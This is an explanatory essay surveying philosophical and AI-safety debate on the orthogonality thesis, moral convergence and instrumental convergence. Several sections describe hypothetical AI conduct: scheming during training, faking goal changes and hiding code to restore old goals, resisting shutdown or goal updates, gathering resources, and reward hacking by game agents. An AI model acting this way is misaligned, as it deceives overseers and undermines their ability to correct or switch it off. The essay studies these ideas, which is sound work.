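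One objection is that the woman has a human mind. Her curiosity might lead her to a discovery in physics that later improves her factories, while a machine that cares only about paperclips might never study physics. Arbital answers that if studying physics would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent machine could work that out and would then study physics as an instrumental goal.

In the comments on the Arbital entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this but thought 99% confidence in it was far too high. He suggested, for example, that systems that want only to reproduce and expand their influence might have a fundamental advantage. The entry also reports his worry that training may produce stable goals only about what a system senses, because developers can't adequately supervise other goals. If the strong conclusion fails, he thinks human values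 are more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that don't work, so evidence against it could be bad news for anyone hoping to build a kind superintelligence.

The strong conclusion also doesn't imply that machines with different goals are equally easy to build. A paperclip machine might think as well as any other once it existed and still be harder to produce with current methods.

### From possible minds to the minds people build

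Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) pictures all possible minds as a large sphere, with all of humanity as a tiny dot inside it. A region around the dot contains minds that may be much more intelligent than humans but that humans would still recognise as people. Most of the sphere lies outside that region, and two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia.

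Yudkowsky uses this picture to warn against claims about all minds. If it takes up to a trillion bits to describe a mind, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions. Any one of the minds they describe could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or prove a claim that at least one does.

This argument is only about what is possible, and it applies to beliefs as well as goals. Arbital concedes that a sceptic could use it to argue that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they would make bad predictions and might never become very capable. The paperclip argument answers this worry better, because wanting paperclips doesn't make a mind worse at predicting how many a factory will produce.

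Even if most possible minds are alien, it doesn't follow that the minds people build will be. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most printed books aren't, because authors don't choose letters at random. Anyone who argues that the minds we build will be alien also has to show that developers' methods don't reliably produce human-like ones.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. It objects that they support this belief with an analogy to evolution rather than evidence.

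*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticised a related argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training to hide its real aims. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. He concluded that, other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

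Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that *neural networks*, the kind of program behind most current AI, can't learn arithmetic. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A network that gets all 992 right could therefore answer the remaining 99,999,008 problems in

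19,999^99,999,008

different ways, and only one of these is correct throughout. Almost all the others get nearly every new problem wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless outside the examples it had seen. In fact, such networks do learn to solve new problems.

Networks can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to classify the training examples almost perfectly but do badly on new ones. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced networks that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close by in the space of possible settings.

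*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) adds that the proportion of friendly goals depends on how one counts goals. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If someone draws a straight line at random from one point on the circle to another, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If the two endpoints are random, the chance is 1/3.
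- If a random point on a random radius fixes the middle of the line, the chance is 1/2.
- If the middle of the line is a random point inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Likewise, nobody can say how likely a random AI is to be friendly without defining "random".

Several readers replied that this concedes too little. One argued that friendly goals will make up a tiny share of possible goals on almost any way of counting, unless the method builds in human values. The post's author responded that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs easily because they are useful. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought it weak when the method of counting has little to do with how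 developers train AI.

Others replied to Belrose and Pope that a sensible count would give simpler possibilities more weight. Correct addition follows a simple rule, while most of the wrong ways to answer 100 million problems follow none. A weighted count therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, but not that they will acquire human values, which are complicated.

Another exchange concerned an AI trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin somewhere else in a few percent of the training games was enough to correct this. One commenter took this as a sign that varied training can remove unwanted goals. But the game-playing AI didn't know it was in training. Another commenter argued that an AI that did know could behave well in every training game,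 whatever its goals, because doing so would help it achieve them later.

This difference limits the comparison with arithmetic. A network that gives the right answer to every sum does everything its developers want, so they can test for success directly. Right answers aren't enough when developers care about motives, because an AI that helps people because it cares about them could pass the same tests as one that helps only until it has enough power. Belrose and Pope have shown that training can hit a very small target, but mainly when developers can check the result.

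*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also questions whether a trained AI would have a separate goal that someone could replace. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by joining separately trained parts. The paper therefore predicts that AI systems will learn many habits that different situations trigger, and describes a "goal" as a convenient summary of those habits. This counts against the claim of no extra difficulty. The machines that training produces may not have a goal that an engineer could swap for another without affecting their intelligence, even if some possible machine does.

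The dispute doesn't settle how likely alien goals are. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument justifies much less confidence than that, because the conclusion of a weak counting argument can still be true.

### A machine with a reason to change its goals

Arbital illustrates the case for goal stability with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he will refuse it because he can foresee that more people would die. Similarly, a paperclip machine would refuse to become kind because a kind machine would make fewer paperclips.

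Bostrom accepts that agents generally have reason to keep their final goals, but he lists exceptions. An agent might drop part of a complicated goal to save memory, if that part will almost never matter. It might already have the final goal of becoming compassionate. Or it might change its goals because other agents can see them and will treat it differently as a result.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the last of these exceptions. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and a *utility function* is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. In the paper's example, a paperclip machine realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but the programmers know that its existing goal would lead it to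 break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

Visibly changing its goals can help a machine achieve its original goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make 1,000 if its programmers let it run, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. It can expect to make 100. If it visibly changes its goals, the chance rises to 80%, but it will make only 500 paperclips because it will spend half its effort serving the programmers. It can then expect to make 400.

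Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI is likely to do this:

1. It expects the change to serve its old goals.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly see what its goals are.

The third condition is hard to meet, because the machine would do even better by only pretending to change. The programmers would want evidence that is hard to fake, so the machine might rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read. It might also hide a program that would later restore the old goal. Its new self wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would have a reason to search its code for such a program.

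In the story, the machine later gives a third of the weight to human flourishing. If it then wants people to flourish for their own sake, it has become an altruist, although it started with no concern for anyone. But it changed because humans could still switch it off. Miller and colleagues say that an AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change, and the full orthogonality thesis would apply to it.

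The effect would be greatest where many similar AI systems compete for scarce resources and even a small disadvantage is fatal. An AI that gives slightly more weight to treating its allies well will attract better allies, so its rivals have to do the same or die out. If this continues, each will give up nearly all of its original goal. They may all end up with almost the same goals, or with a stable mix of aggressive and passive systems. They might also agree to limit the competition, though each would be tempted to cheat.

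A series of changes to a machine's goals can end badly for its original goal, even if each change seemed worthwhile at the time. Suppose a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. A more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks will make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip machine now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by ruling out in advance any later change that would be bad for its original goal, but then its ally would have trusted it less.

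Miller and colleagues say this violates the orthogonality thesis, because an AI's understanding of such bargains, and so its eventual goals, would depend on its intelligence. They distinguish a strong thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples contradict only the strong thesis. A superintelligence that wants paperclips is still possible, but it may not keep that goal if it has to deal with powerful rivals.

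Their argument also bears on which goals are likely. If competition favours certain goals, an observer could predict what the surviving systems would want without knowing what their designers intended. Those goals would be suited to dealing with other powerful agents, and would include concern for humans only if humans could still benefit or threaten the systems.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes this kind of change as a path through the space of possible goals. At one extreme, an AI could settle almost anywhere in that space. At the other, every path leads to a single goal, such as an objectively correct morality. Goals could also settle in a limited number of places. Developers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's final goals and would need to start it close enough to a good place that it ends up there.

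### Whether intelligence can do without values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel challenges the premise that intelligence and values are separate. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. In his example of chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer built from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions, too many for any computer to compare.

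Any intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything it could consider. AI researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. According to Heylighen, animals solve it with values, which direct their attention to what matters. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without working through everything that might happen if it swallowed. Knowledge and values evolved together, so they can't vary independently as the orthogonality thesis requires.

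Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem in a similar way, by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Because people's values influence what they write, the models learn those values along with the facts. If an engineer asks a model how to maximise paperclip production, it will suggest machines and materials. Heylighen says there is zero probability that it will suggest using human flesh, except perhaps if its training data included Bostrom's paperclip example.

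Heylighen thinks that forcing an AI to pursue a single goal would bring the frame problem back. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, blackouts, sunspots and countless other things. Its solutions would also interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but allows rust. He concludes that no amount of computing power would be enough.

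He is right that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what deserves attention, but this doesn't have to come from human ethics. Chess programs face the same enormous number of possible games, and they choose which moves to examine by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. Those estimates are values of a kind, but they serve only the goal of winning. The woman who makes paperclips for pay would likewise learn to watch the price of steel and ignore sunspots, and a paperclip machine could learn to do the same.

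An agent also doesn't need to find the best possible plan. A burglar can succeed without first listing everything that could go wrong. Heylighen's calculations show that perfect optimisation is impossible in the real world, but a machine could pursue a strange goal very effectively without it.

Heylighen's argument is more persuasive against the claim of no extra difficulty. If learning from people is the easiest way for a machine to discover what is relevant, a mind with some human values may be easier to build than a capable mind without them. In 2012, Bostrom expected simple goals to be easier to build into a machine. Heylighen's argument also makes alien goals less likely in AI systems that learn from human writing, if the values they learn affect what they do as well as what they say.

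His argument does little to weaken the claim that intelligent systems could have values that conflict with human ones. In his closing warning, he agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI systems could evolve such values if they copied themselves and no longer had to be useful to people. These systems would have values to guide their attention, as his argument requires, but those values would come from their own struggle to spread.

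## Whether reason alone would favour altruism or egoism

The argument so far treats reasoning as a way of getting what one already wants, but many philosophers think it can also show what is worth wanting. Mathematicians on different planets would presumably agree that 7 + 5 = 12, however their species had evolved. If careful thought could show in the same way that suffering is worth preventing, intelligent minds of every origin would agree on that too. Intelligence would then supply goals, and the best human values would be a good guide to what a superintelligence would want.

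Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* traces the dispute to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason helps people satisfy their desires but doesn't tell them what to desire. Kant's followers hold that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, add that Kant expected more rational beings to see what is right more clearly and to be more strongly motivated to do it. They cite a 2010 paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers discussed this Kantian alternative but accepted that a superintelligence with purely instrumental skill is possible. Kant's view threatens the argument only if such a machine is impossible or very unlikely.

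### What convergence would require

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sets out what would have to be true for every superintelligence to become moral, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It has four parts if we count the strength of the moral motive separately. The table shows what could happen if each part is false, using the example of the machine that wants only digits of pi.

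| Premise | Claim | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. | The machine could know every fact there is, and none of them would require it to protect people. |
| Access | A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn these facts. | It could miss them or get them wrong, and still predict everything it needs for its work. |
| Internalism | Judging something right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. | It could know that it ought to protect people and have no inclination to. |
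| Strength | In such a mind, this motivation overrides every conflicting goal. | It could have some inclination to protect people but want digits more. |

Dung reports a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller. These figures suggest that only a minority of specialists would accept the whole argument, but they don't measure how likely its premises are to be true.

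Some Kantians wouldn't need to assume realism. One reader of the Oxford University Press essay notes that, for Kantians, every agent commits itself to the moral law simply by acting. But the reader adds that this law is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. It might rule out some ways for a machine to pursue its goal of calculating digits of pi without giving it a reason to want anything else.

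Even if all four premises are true, whether a superintelligence would be an altruist or an egoist depends on what the moral facts are.

### Sidgwick's problem

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supported both altruism and egoism, even though they conflict. Davies (2015), in an unpublished draft, traces Sidgwick's case for altruism to two claims he considered self-evident: that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe", and that a rational being should aim at the good in general, not just at a part of it. Together these seemed to imply *universal benevolence*, the principle that each person should count everyone's good equally. But Sidgwick found it just as rational for a person to pursue her own good. He called this conflict the "dualism of practical reason" and never resolved it.

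Suppose that, after a shipwreck, a woman can save either herself, and live another twenty years, or a stranger, who would live another thirty. She should save herself according to egoism, but the stranger according to universal benevolence. If reason supports both principles equally, one mind that reasons perfectly could be an egoist and another an altruist. In that case, intelligence wouldn't make them agree, even if both knew every moral fact and acted on it.

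Universal benevolence requires far more than altruism does. A mother who cares only about herself and her son is an altruist but far from impartial. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) discuss a compromise that Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp thought Sidgwick had overlooked. Self-interest and benevolence might both provide reasons, with the stronger reason deciding each case. A fully rational mind would then be an altruist that still gave its own welfare extra weight.

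### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A *debunking argument* is an attempt to show that people hold a belief for reasons unconnected with its truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill produced this belief. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has any justification for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, the belief comes from natural selection rather than a pill.

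In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) applied this reasoning to human values in general. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Ancestors with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. Street argues that selection directly shaped simpler tendencies rather than the judgements themselves, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that human judgements grew out of these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only when it was useful to the community.

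A moral realist then has to explain how natural selection is related to the moral facts. If there is no relation, human values could match the moral facts only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that selection favoured certain moral convictions because they aided survival than that it favoured ancestors who could recognise moral facts. A parent's conviction that she must feed her child helps the child survive, much as a reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface helps an animal survive. The conviction helps whether or not it corresponds to any moral fact, so the facts add nothing to the explanation.

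Street argues that people can assess a value only by relying on other values. Someone who decides that revenge is wrong because it causes suffering has relied on her belief that suffering is bad. This is Street's answer to a realist who replies that people can reflect on their values and correct them. If selection distorted all of the values people started with, then reflection can't get them closer to the truth.

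Street rejects realism but doesn't conclude that nothing matters. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own attitudes. On this view, a machine with entirely different attitudes would have different reasons, so the convergence argument fails at its first premise. Among the realists who have resisted her conclusion, Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that a realist can escape the dilemma whether one particular claim about value is true or false.

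### Whether evolution undermines egoism but not benevolence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accepted much of Street's reasoning in a 2012 article, but argued that universal benevolence escapes it. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity*, explains their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection explains why people put themselves and their relatives first, so the fact that egoism seems rational is no evidence that it is.
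2. Natural selection doesn't explain why anyone believes in universal benevolence, because acting on it would usually mean leaving fewer descendants.
3. People must therefore have arrived at universal benevolence by reasoning.
4. Universal benevolence is therefore probably true, and Sidgwick's conflict disappears.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection could have preserved reason even though it leads people to some beliefs that make them less likely to survive and reproduce. In their view, the ability that helped early humans solve practical problems also lets people do advanced mathematics, which has no survival value, and selection couldn't easily have removed one use of it without damaging the others. If they are right, a machine that reasoned well enough would find grounds for altruism and none for egoism. In 2016, they called their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

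Crisp objected that selection doesn't favour egoism either, but something closer to concern for relatives. Singer and de Lazari-Radek illustrate this with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he wouldn't die to save one brother but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. This is the break-even point of Hamilton's rule, whereas an egoist would let all ten relatives die unless he would miss them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that egoism isn't quite what selection favours, but answer that looking after oneself usually helps one leave descendants, while helping strangers when it harms one's own interests usually doesn't.

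That answer explains why people give their own welfare extra weight. But few people believe, as an egoist does, that their own welfare is the only thing they have reason to promote. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, suggests that egoism would have been a poor strategy in the small communities where early humans lived, so evolution may even explain why most people reject it.

Kahane's main and more serious objection is that universal benevolence requires counting everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Most people would start with the belief that pain is bad, but few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection, since an animal that enjoyed being injured wouldn't leave many descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine egoism, it should also undermine the belief that pain is bad. A machine convinced only of universal benevolence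 would know that it must treat everyone's good equally, but not whether to relieve their pain.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if evolution can explain every theory of what is good for people, this gives no reason to prefer one theory to another, and one of them may still be true. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they all believe in his greatness because someone brainwashed them. They should stop believing he is great rather than go back to arguing about why.

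Davies raises a different objection, that one person's good could matter no more than another's because nobody's good matters at all from the point of view of the universe. The pi machine could therefore accept Sidgwick's claim about equality, give everyone's welfare a weight of zero, and keep computing pi.

The inference from "people reached this by reasoning" to "it is probably true" is also weak. Hauskeller points out that if moral reasoning is a by-product of a useful ability, that is enough to explain why people believe in universal benevolence, whether or not the belief is true. By-products can mislead people, as when their ability to recognise faces makes them see faces in clouds.

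Culture is another possible explanation. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers who support benevolence. But Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that these traditions mostly base their duties on social roles and returning favours, which is far from counting everyone equally.

Even so, Crisp has moved closer to their conclusion. He imagines one planet where people are willing to give up something valuable for no reason, and another where people give no special weight to their own good. He now finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. He also thinks that egoism depends on each person being a single self that lasts through time, and he has become less confident that such selves exist. But he recommends suspending judgement about which view is correct, because equally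 able philosophers disagree.

Crisp's planets offer some support for the claim that reason doesn't require egoism, which counts against the fear that every superintelligence must be selfish. They offer less support for the claim that reason requires benevolence. A third planet, whose people cared only about digits of pi, would be a harder test, because they wouldn't be wasting anything they valued.

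### What debunking means for the values people give AI

Debunking arguments could affect which values AI developers decide to build into their systems. Dale and Saad begin with an extreme version, in which evolution has left human values deeply mistaken and people have no way to correct them. Nobody could then make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling it to follow "the true morality, whatever that is" wouldn't solve the problem, because the developers' belief that it should do so would be open to the same doubt.

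Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, but narrower ones can still matter. If evolution explains why people value their own species above others, developers might no longer know how to weigh the interests of humans against those of AI systems. They couldn't avoid the problem by building an AI that does what people want, since many people would want it to consider where their values came from.

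An AI could also encounter these arguments by itself. A capable system with internet access would eventually read about the evolution of morality, even if its developers had removed the subject from its training data. If they taught it to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal loyalty, it might go on to reject special concern for friends and family, which has similar roots. It might also notice that humans chose its values and start to doubt them.

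Dale and Saad would therefore rather AI systems changed their values too little than too much, since people can correct an overcautious system later. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. To test it, researchers could invent evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person would be fictional, but the members wouldn't know that. If the parliament needed unanimity, one vote against would block the killing. The design suits decisions that can wait, but not those that must be made quickly, such as when driving on a motorway.

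Dale and Saad's examples show that a machine whose values respond to arguments could reason its way out of good values as well as bad ones. People who hope that reason will make machines kind usually imagine it correcting the bad ones. But any developer who relies on convergence also needs the machine to reason well about some of the hardest questions in philosophy.

### From moral knowledge to motivation

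On Hume's view, even if a superintelligence learned the moral facts, that knowledge alone wouldn't make it do anything, because a belief can't motivate action without a desire. Learning a fact can seem to change what people want when it has only changed their view of how to get it. Someone who learns that her glass of gin contains petrol will stop wanting to drink it, but she still wants a pleasant drink and still wants to stay healthy.

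Bostrom draws support from Hume but doesn't rely on him. He describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh anything those beliefs made it want, so that the strength premise fails.
- It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any such beliefs, so that the access premise fails.
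- It might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and its designers might still be able to make it pursue any goal they chose.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer sense of rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Davies describes a version in which the man's dentist can operate on Tuesday without anaesthetic or on Wednesday with it. If Wednesday is even slightly less convenient, he chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he is as frightened as anyone else would be and will probably try to reschedule.

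Parfit thought this man's preferences were irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that but points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. He might foresee his panic and pay the dentist in advance so that cancelling would cost him more. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would be moral, a superintelligence might lack whatever part of rationality makes a being moral and still plan better than any human. This argument defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at tasks such as prediction and planning, but that is the relevant definition for working out what a machine can do.

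Dung argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. He considers *amoralists*, people who understand moral arguments very well but have no inclination to act on them. A strong internalist doesn't deny that such people exist, but says that when they call killing wrong, they aren't making a sincere moral judgement, because a sincere one would motivate them. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't give anyone a motive to act morally. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that its statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

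Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so internalism can support the convergence argument only if there is a further reason to think that intelligence itself makes a mind capable of sincere moral judgements.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may be closely connected with learning to respond to other features, so that removing one ability would damage the other. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Dung replies that this would show only that a superintelligence could reason well about morality, not that it would care. Dung may be dismissing the argument too quickly, since Railton means a responsiveness that shapes what an agent does. But the near-zero correlation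 between intelligence and psychopathy suggests that the connection between the two abilities isn't strong even in humans.

Dung also gives a historical example, which he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception. This could be a sign that intelligence brings moral insight, but many of those who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, which gave them strong reasons to oppose the regime regardless of their intelligence.

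Dung finds positive evidence for orthogonality in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a system learns to do whatever increases a numerical reward. Developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether this extends to a superintelligence. Perhaps only some rewards can produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems, which might limit the goals a superintelligence could have.

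### Pearce and the view from everywhere

David Pearce thinks that selfishness is a failure of understanding. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he imagines a mind that can represent what it is like to be every other conscious being. He models it on people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel on their own bodies a touch that they see on someone else's. He argues that a person who felt your pain as her own couldn't casually hurt you. In his view, evolution left humans with the illusion that the world centres on them, and a mind that fully understood every perspective would lose that illusion.

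Pearce makes an exception for machines without consciousness, which could fill the world with happiness or misery and never understand what they had done. His claim therefore covers only minds that meet his demanding definition of "full-spectrum" superintelligence. A commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objected that Pearce relies on how humans understand others, by reusing the machinery they use for themselves, and that a superintelligence might predict people by other means. Another commenter replied that a mind which understood others only by those other means wouldn't be full-spectrum, but accepted that it could still take over the world.

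Feeling other people's pain also doesn't guarantee altruism. A machine that relieved your toothache only because it felt the ache too would be an egoist, and it could get the same relief by switching off the part of itself that felt your pain. For Pearce's claim to hold, such a mind would have to stop distinguishing its own welfare from anyone else's. That idea is close to Crisp's doubts about the self, but it is philosophically controversial, and a mind could be very good at planning without accepting it.

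### The two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon raise an objection that doesn't depend on moral realism. They say the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI could escape control only if it had general intelligence like a human's, but more of it, whereas orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal somebody else has set.

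They illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. They object that people who worry about AI think the program could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but could never work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that a program clever enough to think about banks should also be clever enough to ask whether winning is worth it, as humans do when they let a child beat them at chess.

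Häggström replies that the program could ask whether to keep its goal, but its only standard for judging the answer is that current goal. It would therefore nearly always keep it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

The program could also understand that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering, since that is an ordinary fact. If "bad" means "causing suffering", it would agree that the killing was bad and still not care. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", Häggström thinks it would correctly deny that the killing was bad in itself. A more intelligent mind doesn't share all of a less intelligent one's beliefs, and is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is green cheese.

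This reply largely answers the charge of using one word in two senses. Planning a robbery takes a broad understanding of the world, but it is still a search for means to an end, so instrumental intelligence is enough to make the program dangerous. Müller and Cannon are right that humans sometimes revise even their deepest goals. Häggström attributes this partly to people not knowing clearly what they want. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't abandon when they reflect on them. Neither suggestion fully explains a religious conversion. Even so, human examples show only that some minds revise their deepest goals, not that every intelligent mind must.

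Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, and if the convergence argument were sound, no superintelligence could keep an immoral one. He doubts that all of the argument's premises are true but doesn't rule it out, which seems right. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that general intelligence would change a machine's goals. To make their case, they need either the convergence argument or some other reason why reflection would lead a machine towards morality.

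### What convergence would mean for humans

If all superintelligences converged on the true morality, the result might not be good for humans, though people who hope for this convergence usually assume it would be. The Oxford University Press essay suggests that a machine designed to be friendly to people might discover some higher purpose in which they don't matter, and reluctantly set them aside. Pearce says it is unclear whether a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to exist in anything like their present form, though he thinks it would never wantonly hurt them.

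Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would convert them, along with everything else it could reach, into whatever material produces the most. This altruistic machine would therefore kill everyone. Bostrom considered a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way to humans and convert the hundred billion other galaxies. But a machine that always did what was morally best would not spare even one galaxy, so this compromise is possible only if the convergence argument is wrong.

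## Selfish or cooperative behaviour without selfish or kind motives

A mind can take everything within its reach without selfish motives, or be helpful for years without kind ones. A machine that wants only to compute digits of pi needs electricity and hardware, so it has a reason to be useful to people as long as they supply both. If it could get more by pushing them aside, it would have a reason to do that instead, without having become any more selfish. Knowing that a superintelligence is neither an altruist nor an egoist is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

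### Why different goals can call for the same means

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain means would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The prediction becomes more reliable as intelligence increases, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to overlook a useful means.

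Self-preservation is the simplest example. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so the pi machine and a nursing robot that cares about its patients might both resist being switched off.

Agents also have a reason to protect their final goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill that would make him want to kill. Bostrom considers protecting goals more fundamental than survival. Humans tend to put survival first, but only because it is usually one of their final goals. Software can move to another computer or copy itself exactly, so it may care little about any particular body. If the pi machine had a copy in another city, it might let an engineer delete it, since the copy would carry on computing, yet do all it could to stop an update that gave both copies a different goal. An engineer who had only seen it accept deletion could easily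 expect it to accept correction too.

Bostrom's list also includes better reasoning, better technology and more resources. People often accumulate wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with no interest in status might still seek more than a modest amount, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything that serves an agent's goals. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

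In practice, an agent often has to give something up to get these means. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it to illustrate that for some agents, intelligence isn't worth the resources it uses. He also accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology or faces equally strong rivals.

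### One premise, two conclusions

Pinker (2015), a psychologist, argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from elsewhere. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but he found it reassuring. He thought that people who expect robots to seize power are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he attributed despotism to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he added that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

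In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Both sexes are intelligent, so something else must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

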